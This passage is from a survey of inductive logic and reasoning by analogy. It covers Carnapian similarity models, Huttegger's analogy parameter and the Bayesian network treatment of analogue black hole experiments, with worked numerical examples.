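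Huttegger questions whether independence is the right thing to put in the prior. Someone could put all the weight for independence on the single hypothesis that each of the four combinations has a chance of exactly one quarter. That prior might still give too little weight to worlds in which most animals belong to two similar combinations. Someone else could favour such worlds while giving exact independence no probability. Maher's model can produce plausible numbers, but it doesn't show what makes a prior suitable for analogy.

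Maher and Hill also disagree about what a person with no evidence may assume. Maher held that an unobserved thing is probably not a raven, since being a raven is only one of many comparable things it could be. Hill replies that anyone who knows this already has information about ravens and should list it as evidence. On her view, someone who starts without background knowledge must treat a property and its absence alike.

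In 2006 Jan-Willem Romeijn gave similarity a more flexible form. In Hill's account of his model, people are male or female and married or unmarried. One Carnapian rule predicts a person's sex, a second whether a man is married, and a third whether a woman is. Observing a bachelor raises the probability that the next person is male, which counts in favor of a husband, while observing a wife lowers that probability. If a is 1 for each sex and 4 for each marital status, the probability that the next person is a husband starts at 0.25, then rises to 0.30 after one bachelor or falls to 0.17 after one wife.

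The modeller can choose which resemblances matter, and they need not behave like distances in space. But the result depends on which attribute the model predicts first. If it predicted marital status first and sex second, observing a wife would raise the probability of a husband, and observing a bachelor would lower it. Romeijn acknowledged this asymmetry as a limitation. The modeller therefore has to decide whether husbands resemble bachelors more than they resemble wives before using the model.

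### Support from a similar pattern

All of these models compare things by the properties they share. *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity* (Hill and Paris, 2013) instead considers claims that have the same form but concern different things and properties. Suppose the first three pears under a tree are green. This suggests that the pears are alike, so it should not make us less confident that the next three will all have a maggot. Hill and Paris think most people's interest in life on Mars rests on a similar pattern: Earth and Mars are planets with fairly similar ages and orbits, and life is abundant on Earth.

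Under Hill and Paris's Counterpart Principle, learning a claim θ′ must never lower the probability of a claim θ if θ′ is formed by replacing every individual and every property in θ with new ones. Hill and Paris proved that this holds for every probability function that treats individuals alike, treats properties alike, and can be extended to any number of further properties while still doing both.

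The proof turns whole claims into something like coin tosses. We make an endless series of copies of θ, each about new individuals and new properties. Because the probability function treats all of these alike, swapping two copies changes nothing, so the series of true and false copies is exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem the copies behave like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias p. Writing E for an average over the possible values of p, we get

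$$P(\theta \mid \theta') = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} \geq E[p] = P(\theta)$$

since the average of a square is never less than the square of the average.

The condition about further properties is necessary. Hill and Paris describe a case with only two properties, in which exactly one varies and the other is the same for everything. Let θ be the claim that one individual has the first property and another lacks it, and let θ′ be the matching claim about the second property and two other individuals. The probability of θ starts at 1/8. Once we learn θ′, we know that the second property varies, so the first does not and θ is impossible.

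The theorem guarantees that learning the counterpart θ′ won't lower the probability of θ, but not that it will raise it. Hill and Paris identify a family of probability functions, the Nix-Paris continuum, for which learning θ′ never makes a difference. Under Carnap's rule, learning θ′ raises the probability in most cases, but the increase can be tiny. For example, if every a is 1, learning that two pears are green raises the probability that two others have maggots from 0.300 to 0.302.

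The principle also doesn't take relevance into account. In the formal language, "green" and "has a maggot" are only labels, so two green pears would support the claim that two trains will be late as much as they would support a claim about maggots. Hill and Paris attribute this to studying the logic without any particular interpretation. But then most of what makes pears good evidence about other pears has to come from the interpretation.

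### Counting similar outcomes directly

We can make the influence of similarity last by letting each observation count partly towards similar outcomes. Suppose every a is 1, and each red or orange flower adds 0.8 to the weight of its own colour and 0.2 to the other's, while a blue flower adds 1 to blue. Red-red-orange then has a probability of 0.042, and red-orange-red 0.040. The probability depends on the order of the flowers, so the rule is not exchangeable.

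In 1981, the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto developed the first detailed systems in which similarity has this kind of direct effect. Domenico Costantini followed in 1983 and Theo Kuipers in 1984. They had not given up on Carnap's project. In *Inductive Analogy in Carnapian Spirit* (1984), Kuipers described his own and Niiniluoto's assessments of the project's internal strength as the most positive on offer.

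Kuipers also proposed a principle called virtual analogy. Seeing an orange flower instead of a red one should reduce the probability of red less than seeing an orange flower instead of a blue one reduces the probability of blue. This principle compares reductions in probability, whereas Carnap's compares the support that different observations give to one outcome. Hill gives an example in which Maher's product of separate tallies satisfies Carnap's principle but violates Kuipers's, so the two principles express different ideas of how similarity should affect probabilities.

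Spohn (1981), in *Analogy and Inductive Logic*, criticised Niiniluoto's systems on several grounds. He could see no reason why the order of observations should matter merely because some outcomes are similar. He also found that observing an outcome could make it less probable. In one of the systems, similarity affects only unobserved outcomes. In Spohn's example, with four outcomes and a λ of 100, an unobserved outcome that resembles one already seen has a probability of 0.278. Once it is observed, it loses the bonus for similarity and its probability falls to 0.255.

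Spohn's remaining objection was that the rule above violates Reichenbach's axiom. The axiom requires that if the observed frequency of an outcome approaches a limit, its predictive probability must approach the same limit. Suppose that over thousands of flowers, 10 per cent are red, 50 per cent orange and 40 per cent blue. However many flowers the botanist counts, the rule gives red a probability of about 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.18, rather than 0.10. Spohn thought the influence of similarity should vanish in the limit, and Costantini raised the same difficulty.

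Huttegger replies that the axiom is wrong where outcomes depend on each other and the dependence persists. Overall frequencies do not show this dependence, so anyone who knows of it should use it in predictions. Suppose it rains on a third of all days, but on two thirds of the days that follow a rainy one. On a rainy evening, a forecaster should put the chance of rain the next day at two thirds rather than the overall frequency of one third.

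This shows that Reichenbach's axiom cannot be a universal requirement, but it doesn't justify every rule that violates the axiom. The forecaster departs from the overall frequency because she has evidence that today's weather affects tomorrow's. The botanist who keeps giving red a probability of 0.18 needs a comparable reason, and the resemblance between the two colours isn't one. Huttegger himself finds the systems of Niiniluoto, Costantini and Kuipers somewhat ad hoc, because nobody has made clear what symmetries they assume.

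Spohn tried to build a system that respected Reichenbach's axiom. He left the observed counts alone and redistributed only the imaginary ones, reducing an outcome's share when it was unlike the outcomes already seen. Since the imaginary counts are limited, the real ones eventually dominate. He gave up exchangeability because he found it too hard to satisfy along with his other conditions. With sixteen combinations of four properties, each starts with a probability of 0.0625. After one observation, the observed combination rises to 0.0957. Combinations that differ from it in one property fall to 0.0620, and the one that differs in all four falls to 0.0578.

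Spohn admitted that the numbers were not very impressive and that his reasons for choosing the formula were soft. He also doubted that anybody had clear enough intuitions to choose between such formulas. We might expect that the more alike two things already are, the more likely they are to agree in further respects. Or we might always expect some difference, so that the more unlike two things already are, the more likely they are to agree in the remaining respects.

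Carnap's original continuum had one adjustable number. With sixteen combinations, Spohn's system has 120 distances, two further numbers and a function to choose. Spohn concluded that with analogy "we are thrown back to the subjectivistic position". His system is good evidence for this, because it satisfies most of the conditions he set and still leaves the user to decide nearly everything about the strength of an analogy.

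### Two similar coins

De Finetti had started from the subjective position. In 1938 he studied observations of different types, such as tosses of two coins that look alike but may have different biases. A person may think the order of each coin's tosses makes no difference, without being willing to exchange a toss of one coin for a toss of the other. This is partial exchangeability, and de Finetti regarded it as a form of reasoning by analogy.

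His representation theorem extends to this case. Call the coin with the longer record the source and the other the target. Let p be the target's bias and q the source's. A particular sequence with h heads in n tosses of the target and k heads in m tosses of the source has the probability

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 p^h(1-p)^{n-h}\,q^k(1-q)^{m-k}\,d\mu(p,q)$$

where μ is a prior over pairs of biases. For an analogy, μ has to lie between a prior that treats the biases as unrelated and one that allows only pairs in which p equals q.

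Suppose two coins, the source and the target, each have either an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of landing heads. The two biases are equally likely, and there is an 80 per cent chance that both coins have the same one. The target starts with a 0.5 probability of heads. One head on the source raises this to 0.61, while one head on the target itself would raise it to 0.68. If a thousand tosses leave no doubt that the source favours heads, the target has an 80 per cent chance of favouring heads too, so its probability of heads is 0.68, the same as after one head on the target alone. More tosses of the source would not raise it further.

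The table shows what happens if the target then lands tails several times in a row.

| Tails on the target so far | Probability of heads next, source never tossed | Probability of heads next, source known to favour heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

One tail cancels the source's whole contribution, and after four tails the source makes almost no difference. The source provides information only about the target's bias, and the target's own tosses provide better information about it. With a stronger prior link, the source's influence would last longer, but enough tosses of the target will overcome it as long as the prior leaves some probability for every combination of biases.

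A car buyer in de Finetti's position would rely on evidence from her neighbour's car at first, but much less after driving her own for four years. This is right for two coins, because their tosses are unconnected once their biases are fixed. Huttegger argues that other cases may differ. If a drug's success in men and in women keeps depending on the same changing environment, a trial in one group may remain informative about the other, however many patients doctors have already treated in both.

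## Huttegger's rule: a weight for analogy derived from axioms, 2016 to 2019

Suppose doctors have given a new drug to twenty men, and eighteen have improved. No woman has taken it yet. A doctor about to treat the first woman thinks the men's results should count, but less than other women's results would. She could give each man's result half the weight of a woman's. The lasting rules of the 1980s also gave partial credit, in their case for similar outcomes, but it was unclear what someone using one of them was assuming.

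In 2016 Huttegger set out the assumptions someone would have to accept about two types of observation, here women and men, for a rule of this kind to follow. *Analogical Predictive Probabilities* (Huttegger 2019) gives the general result for any finite number of types. A doctor can compare the assumptions with what she believes about the drug, and if she rejects one of them, she has no reason to use the rule.

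### The assumptions

Call women type 1 and men type 2, and suppose that each patient improves, stays the same or gets worse.

Partial exchangeability makes the order of results within each group irrelevant. Huttegger's first assumption, generalised partial exchangeability, is weaker and has two parts. If doctors treat two women in a row, "improves, then stays the same" must be as probable as "stays the same, then improves", whatever the record so far. If they treat a man between the two women, swapping the women's results must also leave the probability of the sequence unchanged, but only when his result differs from both of theirs.

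The exception makes room for a lasting influence. Suppose each man counts as half a woman in predictions about women, while women do not count at all in predictions about men. Nobody has taken the drug yet, and all three results start out equally probable, with every a equal to 1. Consider two possible series:

| First woman | Man | Second woman | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| improves | stays the same | stays the same | 0.037 |
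| stays the same | stays the same | improves | 0.025 |

In the first series, the man's result comes before the matching result in a woman and makes it more probable. In the second, it comes afterwards, so it cannot raise that probability. Partial exchangeability would require the two series to be equally probable. Huttegger's version allows their probabilities to differ because the man's result matches one of the women's.

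Under the modified sufficientness postulate, the probability that the next woman improves can depend on only four numbers: how many women have improved, how many men have improved, how many women the doctors have treated, and how many men they have treated. It cannot depend on whether the men who did not improve stayed the same or got worse. The postulate allows for similarity between groups but still excludes similarity between outcomes. For example, the botanist's orange flower can count towards orange in a related species, but not towards red in either species.

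Regularity requires every finite series of patients and results to have a probability above zero. The last assumption is that the types of later patients carry no information about the next outcome. Learning that the patient after next will be a man must not change the doctor's probability that the next patient, a woman, will improve.

The theorem also requires that results within a group are not independent, since otherwise nobody could learn from them, and that there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two, such as success and failure, the modified sufficientness postulate adds no constraint, and a further assumption has to replace it, as with the Johnson-Carnap rule. Huttegger's own examples, whether a metal conducts electricity and whether a treatment works, both have two outcomes, so the theorem covers them only with that further assumption.

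### The rule and its urns

The modified sufficientness postulate makes the prediction a straight line in the counts, by the same reasoning as for the flowers. With the totals fixed, each further woman who improved adds a fixed amount to the probability that the next woman improves, and each further man who improved adds another fixed amount. The analogy parameter b is the second amount divided by the first. The remaining assumptions keep b and the a's constant as the record grows. For the next woman, the probability of result i is

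$$P(i \mid \text{record, next is type 1}) = \frac{n_{i1} + b\,n_{i2} + a_{i1}}{N_1 + b\,N_2 + \sum_j a_{j1}}$$

Here nᵢ₁ and nᵢ₂ are the numbers of women and men who have had result i, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of women and men treated, and the a's are numbers of imaginary patients, as in the Johnson-Carnap rule. The formula for the next man has the same form, with the groups exchanged and a separate analogy parameter, c.

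If b and c are both zero, the doctor has two separate Johnson-Carnap rules and learns nothing about women from men. If both are 1 and the two groups have the same a's, she treats all patients as exchangeable. The two parameters can differ, so men can count for more in predictions about women than women do in predictions about men. Neither parameter can be negative, so the rule cannot represent a case in which one type's success counts against the other's, as when two firms bid for the same contracts.

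Huttegger shows that two urns, one for women and one for men, can generate these probabilities. Each urn starts with one ball for each result, and the ball's weight is the corresponding a. We first choose the order of women and men at random, by any method that gives every finite order some chance. For each man, we draw a ball from the men's urn, with heavier balls more likely to come up, and read his result from its label. We then put the ball back and add a new ball with the same label to each urn, of weight 1 in the men's and weight b in the women's. For each woman, we do the same with the urns swapped, except that the ball added to the men's urn has weight c.

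### Eighteen improvements in twenty

Let every a equal 1. Since no woman has taken the drug, the women's urn contains only the three balls it started with and whatever the men have added. The probability that the first woman improves is

$$\frac{0 + 18b + 1}{0 + 20b + 3}$$

| b | Twenty men count as | Probability that the first woman improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no women | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 2 women | 0.56 |
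| 0.5 | 10 women | 0.77 |
| 1 | 20 women | 0.83 |

The theorem establishes that there are constants a and b but does not give their values. To find her own b, a doctor can ask how much one man's improvement would change her expectations of a woman. By Huttegger's test, b is positive if the man's improvement would make the woman's more probable, and b is larger the closer it would bring that probability to 1. If every a is 1, the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.35 when b is 0.1, and to 0.43 when b is 0.5. Few people could say confidently which of these values of b describes them, but the difference between the resulting probabilities grows from 0.07 after one man to 0.21 after twenty.

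The a's matter as much. If every a is 5 and b is 0.5, the first woman's probability of improving is 14/25, or 0.56, the same as when every a is 1 and b is 0.1. Before any woman has taken the drug, only the ratio between b and the a's affects the prediction, so two doctors who chose these different values would make the same prediction however many men they had observed. They would start to disagree once they had results from women. If one of the first ten women improves, the doctor with the larger a's and b puts the next woman's probability at 0.43, and the other doctor puts it at 0.25.

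The weight b sets how much each man's result counts towards the prediction for women, not how alike the groups are. Suppose b is only 0.01, so that a hundred men count as one woman, and 18,000 out of 20,000 men have improved. If every a equals 1, the first woman's probability of improving is 0.89. Any positive b will bring this probability as close to 0.9 as we like if the trial on men is large enough. For the two similar coins of the last section, however, even a thousand tosses of the source could not raise the target's probability of heads above 0.68, because there was always a 20 per cent chance that the coins had different biases. A doctor who suspects that women's hormones may block the drug altogether has a doubt like the one about the coins. She cannot express it with a small b, because it should remain no matter how many men improve.

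With more than two types, each source has its own parameter for a given target, and a source with a larger parameter has more influence. The rule can therefore give the order that Achinstein wanted for his metals. Suppose a chemist gives platinum a parameter of 0.5 and oxygen one of 0.05, and starts with an a of 1 both for having property H and for lacking it. The probability that rhodium has H is then 0.60 if platinum has it, 0.51 if oxygen has it, and 0.49 if oxygen lacks it. The chemist gets this order because she entered a larger number for platinum, so the result reflects her judgement of similarity but doesn't show whether that judgement was right.

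Huttegger thinks it plausible to limit b to at most 1 when it measures analogy, since every type is presumably most analogous to itself. He states this as an optional postulate that an outcome in a man must never raise the probability of the same outcome in a woman more than that outcome in another woman would. But he also suggests treating the types as sources of information, so that a b above 1 means the second source is more trustworthy than the first. For example, if type 1 is readings from a home thermometer, type 2 is readings from a hospital one, and b is 2, each hospital reading counts as two home readings. This interpretation is natural if we want to know whether the patient has a fever. But the formula for type 1 gives the probability of the next type 1 observation, which here is the home thermometer's next reading. If that thermometer always reads a degree too high, its own past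 readings predict the next one better than the hospital readings do.

### What lasting influence commits a person to

Suppose the doctors go on to treat equal numbers of women and men, and 10 per cent of the women improve but 90 per cent of the men do. As the numbers grow, the a's stop mattering. With b at 0.5, the probability that the next woman improves approaches

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.37$$

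The doctor's probability that the next woman will improve is 0.36 after twenty patients in each group and 0.37 after a thousand. It never falls to 0.1, the proportion of women who improve, and if the trend continues it will stay at about 0.37.

The influence of the men's results lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving. If the trial on men had stopped at eighteen improvements in twenty, then after a thousand women, a hundred of whom improved, the probability that the next woman improves would be 0.11. If the doctors kept treating ten men for every woman, that probability would settle at 0.77. The value it settles at depends on how many men and women the doctors happen to treat, which is hard to justify if the question is how the drug works in women.

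Such predictions violate Reichenbach's axiom. Spohn wanted every system to satisfy this axiom, but Huttegger rejects it for cases of lasting dependence. Huttegger thinks that several logics of analogy are legitimate and that which one is appropriate depends on a person's assumptions about the process.

Even if we accepted the axiom, it would settle little in practice. A doctor could use a b of 0.5 for the first million patients and a b of zero for the rest, and her predictions would still converge to the women's frequency. Nielsen and Wofsey, in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*, make the general point that, for a single series of yes-or-no outcomes, any finite set of predictions, however strange, can belong to a method that converges. The right prediction for the fiftieth patient depends on how the doctor thinks the results come about.

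Huttegger's examples of lasting dependence are less clear than they appear. He suggests that metals may show it, because a common cause presumably explains why several of them conduct electricity. But a stable common cause gives us a reason to expect rhodium to resemble platinum before we have tested rhodium. Once we have tested rhodium a thousand times, another test of platinum tells us nothing more about rhodium, and de Finetti's partial exchangeability already represents this.

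The drug trial is a better example if the environment that both groups share keeps changing, as when a virus produces a new strain each winter. But Huttegger's rule uses only totals, so it gives a man treated three winters ago the same weight as one treated yesterday, even though the strain has changed.

The rule fits best where outcomes make similar outcomes more likely, as draws from the urns do. For example, two neighbouring towns might each have branches of the same three restaurants, and people might choose partly by copying earlier diners. Each visit to a restaurant would then attract more visitors to that restaurant in the same town and, to a lesser extent, in the other town. Mathematicians have studied urns that interact in this way. *Synchronization of Reinforced Stochastic Processes with a Network-based Interaction* (2016) describes a simple version in which each urn, with probability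 p, draws from the combined contents of all the urns, and otherwise draws only from itself. The urn then receives a ball of the colour drawn. *Fluctuation Theorems for Synchronization of Interacting Polya's urns* (2014) reports that, in a related model, any amount of interaction makes the proportions in all the urns converge, with probability 1, to the same random limit. *Networks of reinforced stochastic processes* (2022) reviews similar results for larger networks.

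Huttegger's urns behave in the same way if b is positive and both types keep turning up in similar numbers. On average, a draw from the women's urn leaves its proportions unchanged, while a draw from the men's urn pulls the women's proportions towards the men's. The expected gap between the urns can therefore only shrink, and in the long run it disappears. So a doctor who uses the rule with a b of 0.5 is certain from the start that women and men will eventually improve at the same rate. Under her assumptions, there is zero probability that the rates will remain permanently at 10 per cent for women and 90 per cent for men.

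If the assumptions behind the rule are true, the two frequencies and the prediction all converge to the same value, and the conflict with Reichenbach's axiom never arises. If the frequencies stay apart, the prediction of 0.37 comes from assumptions that the record has discredited. Lasting analogy is therefore a stronger commitment than "continuing dependence" suggests, because it implies that the two frequencies converge. A doctor who thinks that the groups influence each other but may differ permanently needs a different model.

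With this rule she also cannot find out that she chose b badly, because b never changes. She could solve this by mixing two rules, as Skyrms did for the wheel of fortune. Suppose she gives b = 0 and b = 0.5 equal probability. Of the first twenty men, eighteen improve, one stays the same and one gets worse. Then she treats ten women, of whom one improves, five stay the same and four get worse. These results are about 147 times as probable if b is 0 as if b is 0.5, so her probability for b = 0 rises from one half to over 99 per cent. The next woman's probability of improving is then 0.16, whereas with b fixed at 0.5 it would be 0.48. But to learn in this way how good her analogy is, she has to give up the modified sufficientness postulate, one of the assumptions from which Huttegger derived the rule, because the other patients' results now help to decide between the two values of b.

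### Where the assumptions fail, and later work

Huttegger calls the assumption about future types a significant restriction. It fails, for example, in a bandit problem, where someone has to choose between options while still learning how well each one works. Suppose a doctor has two drugs, which are the types, and keeps using one while it works and switches when it fails. If we learn that the patient after next will get the same drug as the next one, we can infer that the next patient probably improved. The future type is then evidence about the next outcome, so the theorem no longer applies. The same difficulty can arise whenever people choose what to examine next because of what they have just found.

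Few authors have taken the theorem further. PhilArchive lists seven works, dated from 2016 to 2024, that cite the 2019 paper. Six have abstracts, none of which describes an extension of the theorem or an objection to it. No later title in the publication list of Huttegger (2024) mentions analogy.

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on a person's predictions for ordinary partial exchangeability. Someone who wants an analogy that fades can therefore check her predictions directly, without first choosing a prior over pairs of biases. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská report, in an abstract on the same PhilArchive list, that two analogies based on different structural similarities, as in the Counterpart Principle, may together support a conclusion less than each would by itself. Huttegger's rule cannot produce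 this effect for sources whose results all agree. If every patient in a second group also improved, and that group has a positive analogy parameter, adding it always raises the probability that the next woman will improve.

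## Can an experiment on one system confirm a theory about another? The Bayesian network model, 2017 to 2021

The models discussed so far predict a next observation, such as the colour of a flower or the result of a treatment. Scientists also use analogies to test theories about things they cannot observe. No physicist has detected heat coming from a black hole, but several groups have experimented on flowing water and very cold gases, which obey equations similar to those for black holes. To say what these experiments show about black holes, we need a model in which evidence about one system can change the probability of a theory about another.

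### Black holes and waterfalls

A black hole has an event horizon, a boundary that light cannot cross outwards. In 1975 Stephen Hawking applied quantum theory to fields around a black hole and calculated that it should give off heat. The temperature of this Hawking radiation is

$$T = \frac{\hbar\,\kappa}{2\pi}$$

where κ is the surface gravity, roughly the pull of gravity at the horizon, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. (The units make the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1.) Large black holes have a low surface gravity and are therefore very cold. Hartmann, Dardashti and colleagues (2017), in *Dumb Holes and Bayesian Confirmation*, put the temperature at billionths of a kelvin and call a direct test virtually impossible. The microwave radiation left over from the early universe is several million times hotter and drowns the signal.

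In 1981 the physicist William Unruh compared a black hole to a waterfall. If the water falls faster than sound travels through it, a fish that has gone over the edge cannot be heard upstream. The place where the water reaches the speed of sound is a horizon for sound, and physicists call such a system a dumb hole. Unruh showed that small sound waves in a suitable flow obey an equation of the same form as Hawking's. The horizon should therefore emit phonons, the quanta of sound, at a temperature given by the same formula, where κ is now the fluid's acceleration at the horizon.

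For water flowing through a nozzle one millimetre in radius, that temperature is about a millionth of a kelvin. Nobody could detect it in water at room temperature (about 300 kelvin), so experimenters turned to other systems. Weinfurtner and colleagues, including Unruh, used waves on the surface of flowing water. They put an obstacle in a tank to make the water shallower, which speeds up the current and slows the waves. Waves travelling upstream stop where the current outruns them. They can't enter the region beyond, so the tank imitates a black hole running backwards in time. The incoming waves turned into pairs of outgoing waves, whose relative sizes matched the thermal pattern that Hawking's calculation predicts. But the experimenters made the incoming waves themselves and measured only the classical part of the effect. A black hole would have to radiate spontaneously, through quantum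 fluctuations.

Jeff Steinhauer reported this spontaneous effect in 2016 in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum fluid. He measured entanglement, a quantum correlation, between phonons on the two sides of the horizon, rather than measuring the radiation directly. Nobody could do this with a black hole, because one side of its horizon is out of reach. Steinhauer spoke of "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", while the physicist Daniel Harlow said that work of this kind "won't teach us anything about black holes". Other physicists questioned whether Steinhauer had found the effect even in the condensate, and by early 2019 nobody had produced an uncontested and repeated demonstration of it.

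### From matching equations to a shared assumption

In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) defend a version of Steinhauer's view. They contrast dumb hole experiments with Reid's argument for life on other planets. Reid listed similarities without doing an experiment, whereas an experimenter prepares a system to satisfy a model's assumptions and then learns something new from it. They call the experimental method analogue simulation and give five requirements for it. One model must describe the source adequately, another must describe the target adequately, and the two must have the same mathematical form over the relevant range of conditions. Scientists must also be able to observe the behaviour being studied in the source but not in the target.

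Dardashti and colleagues require a reason for the equations to match that comes from outside both models and is supported by evidence. They illustrate this with gravity and static electricity, both of which weaken with the square of the distance. If space had four dimensions instead of three, both would weaken with the cube. But the weak nuclear force acts in the same three dimensions and does not follow the inverse-square law, because the particles that carry it have mass. To infer a fact about gravity from a test on electric charges, one would therefore need to know what makes the equations match and whether gravity meets that condition too.

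For black holes, the doubtful condition concerns very short wavelengths. Gravity stretches the radiation as it escapes, so the waves get shorter as we trace them back to the horizon. Eventually they are shorter than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail. Hawking's calculation therefore uses a theory at scales where physicists don't trust it. The calculation for fluids has the same fault, since it traces sound back to wavelengths shorter than the distance between molecules, where sound cannot exist.

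*On the Universality of the Hawking Effect* (Unruh and Schützhold, 2005) gives three conditions under which the fault barely affects Hawking's prediction. The short-wavelength physics must single out a frame of reference that falls freely with the space or fluid around it. The shortest waves must start in their lowest energy state, and they must evolve much faster than anything around them changes. Then the radiation comes out almost exactly as Hawking predicted, whatever the small-scale structure. Philosophers call this a universality argument. Finding the effect in water, condensates and light in glass would be evidence that their different small-scale structures don't matter. Dardashti and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that this experimental evidence did not yet exist.

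### The network and its conditions

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, turned the argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which claims bear directly on which others. (A revised version appeared in 2019.) The network has four claims:

- X: physics at very short wavelengths does not significantly affect Hawking radiation.
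- M: the model of the black hole is adequate.
- A: the model of the laboratory system is adequate.
- E: the experiment finds the predicted effect.

Arrows run from X to M, from X to A, and from A to E. No arrow connects M and A, so a laboratory result can affect the probability of M only by changing the probability of X. Without X, the two models would rest on unrelated assumptions, and the experiment would not change the probability of M even though the equations match.

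The paper proves that E raises the probability of M under four conditions:

$$\tfrac12 < P(X) < 1, \qquad P(M \mid X) > P(M \mid \text{not-}X)$$

$$P(A \mid X) > P(A \mid \text{not-}X), \qquad P(E \mid A) > P(E \mid \text{not-}A)$$

The theorem also holds for any P(X) strictly between 0 and 1. Dardashti and colleagues put it above one half because they think Unruh and Schützhold's result gives a rational person reason to. This reading is generous, because Unruh and Schützhold also found counterexamples that did not look artificial, in which the radiation departs strongly from Hawking's prediction. They concluded that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question".

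The size of the increase is

$$P(M \mid E) - P(M) = \frac{P(X)\,P(\text{not-}X)}{P(E)} \times d_M \times d_A \times d_E$$

where d_M is the difference between P(M | X) and P(M | not-X), d_A is the same difference for A, and d_E is the difference between P(E | A) and P(E | not-A). If any of the three differences is zero, the experiment makes no difference to M.

Suppose a physicist thinks the laboratory model has a 0.9 probability of being adequate if X is true and 0.3 if X is false. She chooses 0.8 and 0.2 for the black hole model. The experiment has a 0.9 probability of finding the effect if the laboratory model is adequate and 0.1 if it is not. The probability of a positive result is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if X is true, and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 if X is false. If she starts with a probability of 0.5 for X, a positive result raises it to 0.41/0.58, or about 0.71. This raises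 the probability that the black hole model is adequate from 0.50 to 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.62.

The table gives results for other starting points, and for positive results in five different media if the same numbers apply to each.

| Prior probability of X | M before any experiment | M after one positive result | M after positive results in five media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
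| 0.01 | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At 0 or 1 the experiment has no effect, because no evidence can move a probability that starts there. At 0.01 one result has very little effect, but further media would eventually persuade even this sceptic, and after ten her probability for M would be 0.79. It can never pass 0.80, the probability of the black hole model if X is certain, since X being true does not guarantee that everything else in the model is right. Dardashti and colleagues prove in general that the total gain cannot exceed

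$$P(\text{not-}X) \times \big[P(M \mid X) - P(M \mid \text{not-}X)\big]$$

In their own examples, a physicist who starts with P(X) above one half learns little more after three or four kinds of experiment. This assumes that the results are connected only through X. If five groups used the same faulty method to analyse their data, their five positive results would be much weaker evidence for X.

The matching equations do not appear in the network. Dardashti and colleagues acknowledge that E could raise the probability of M even if the equations had different forms, provided that both models depended on X. The match helps scientists find the shared assumption and identify which feature of a black hole corresponds to the sound they measure. The strength of the analogy comes from the differences between the conditional probabilities, as it did for the car buyer with her 0.7 and 0.3. X closely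 resembles what Norton calls a fact of analogy.

### Does the model assume what it sets out to show?

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that no number of dumb holes can confirm anything about black holes. The experiments can show that anything accurately described by the current theory of black holes would radiate. Whether actual black holes fit that description is a separate question, and the second of the original five requirements, that the target's model is adequate, presupposes that they do. A pendulum and an electric circuit also obey matching equations, but physicists can check directly that each behaves as its equation predicts.

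Other evidence for the black hole theory is thin. It correctly implies that light bends near heavy objects, but many rival theories could imply that too. It is also used in a successful prediction about the distribution of matter in the early universe, but that prediction depends on a disputed account of the universe's first moments. Detecting Hawking radiation from a real black hole would therefore be very valuable, because it would test both the theory and the assumption about short wavelengths. Crowther and colleagues object that the argument from dumb holes presupposes what such a detection would test.

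The network requires less, only some chance that X is true and some dependence of M on X. Crowther and colleagues grant this but object to drawing the arrow from X to M at all. They say that if we allow it, enough laboratory work could make us more and more confident that black holes radiate "without ever looking at a black hole". They also quote Thébault's earlier suggestion that a range of experiments might give conclusive support, but the network does not produce that result. With the physicist's numbers, the probability stops at 0.80, and the later version of the Bayesian paper denies that even a very wide range of experiments would be conclusive.

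They add an example from the philosophy of mind. A functionalist thinks that any system with the right organisation is conscious, and gives this claim a probability of 0.75, while a dualist gives it 0.01. Both then observe thousands of conscious humans. If each observation raised the probability of functionalism a little, the dualist would eventually have to agree that the population of China, suitably organised, would be conscious too. She would reasonably object that observing humans does not address the question.

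Her protest is sound, but the network does not require her to change her mind, because a dualist expects humans to be conscious whether or not functionalism is true. For her, P(A | X) and P(A | not-X) are equal, so d_A is zero and evidence from a million humans leaves her probability at 0.01. The example does show that, to provide much support, a positive result has to surprise people who reject X. Suppose physicists understand condensates so well that they would give the laboratory model a probability of 0.8 even if X were false. A positive result then raises the probability of M only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

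Dardashti and colleagues conclude from a related theorem that physicists would learn more about black holes from a medium they understand less well, such as superfluid helium-3, than from a condensate. Whether this is true depends on why physicists are more confident in their model of the condensate. The proof lets P(X), P(A | X) and P(A | not-X) all change with the probability of A. If only P(A | X) rises, from 0.9 to 1, the physicist is more confident in the laboratory model but learns slightly more from the experiment, which raises the probability of M to 0.64 instead of 0.62.

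The objection to the arrow from X to M is harder to answer, because X is a claim about every kind of system. We can split it into two claims, that short wavelengths don't matter in laboratory fluids and that they don't matter in black holes. The experiments bear directly only on the first. Suppose the physicist gives each claim a probability of 0.5, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that both are true or both false. One positive result then raises the probability of M to 0.57 instead of 0.62, and no number of results could raise it above 0.68. The two similar coins had the same limit, for the same reason. If she thinks the two claims are independent, the probability of M stays at 0.50. She can't learn from experiments on fluids whether she should treat the claims as linked or independent.

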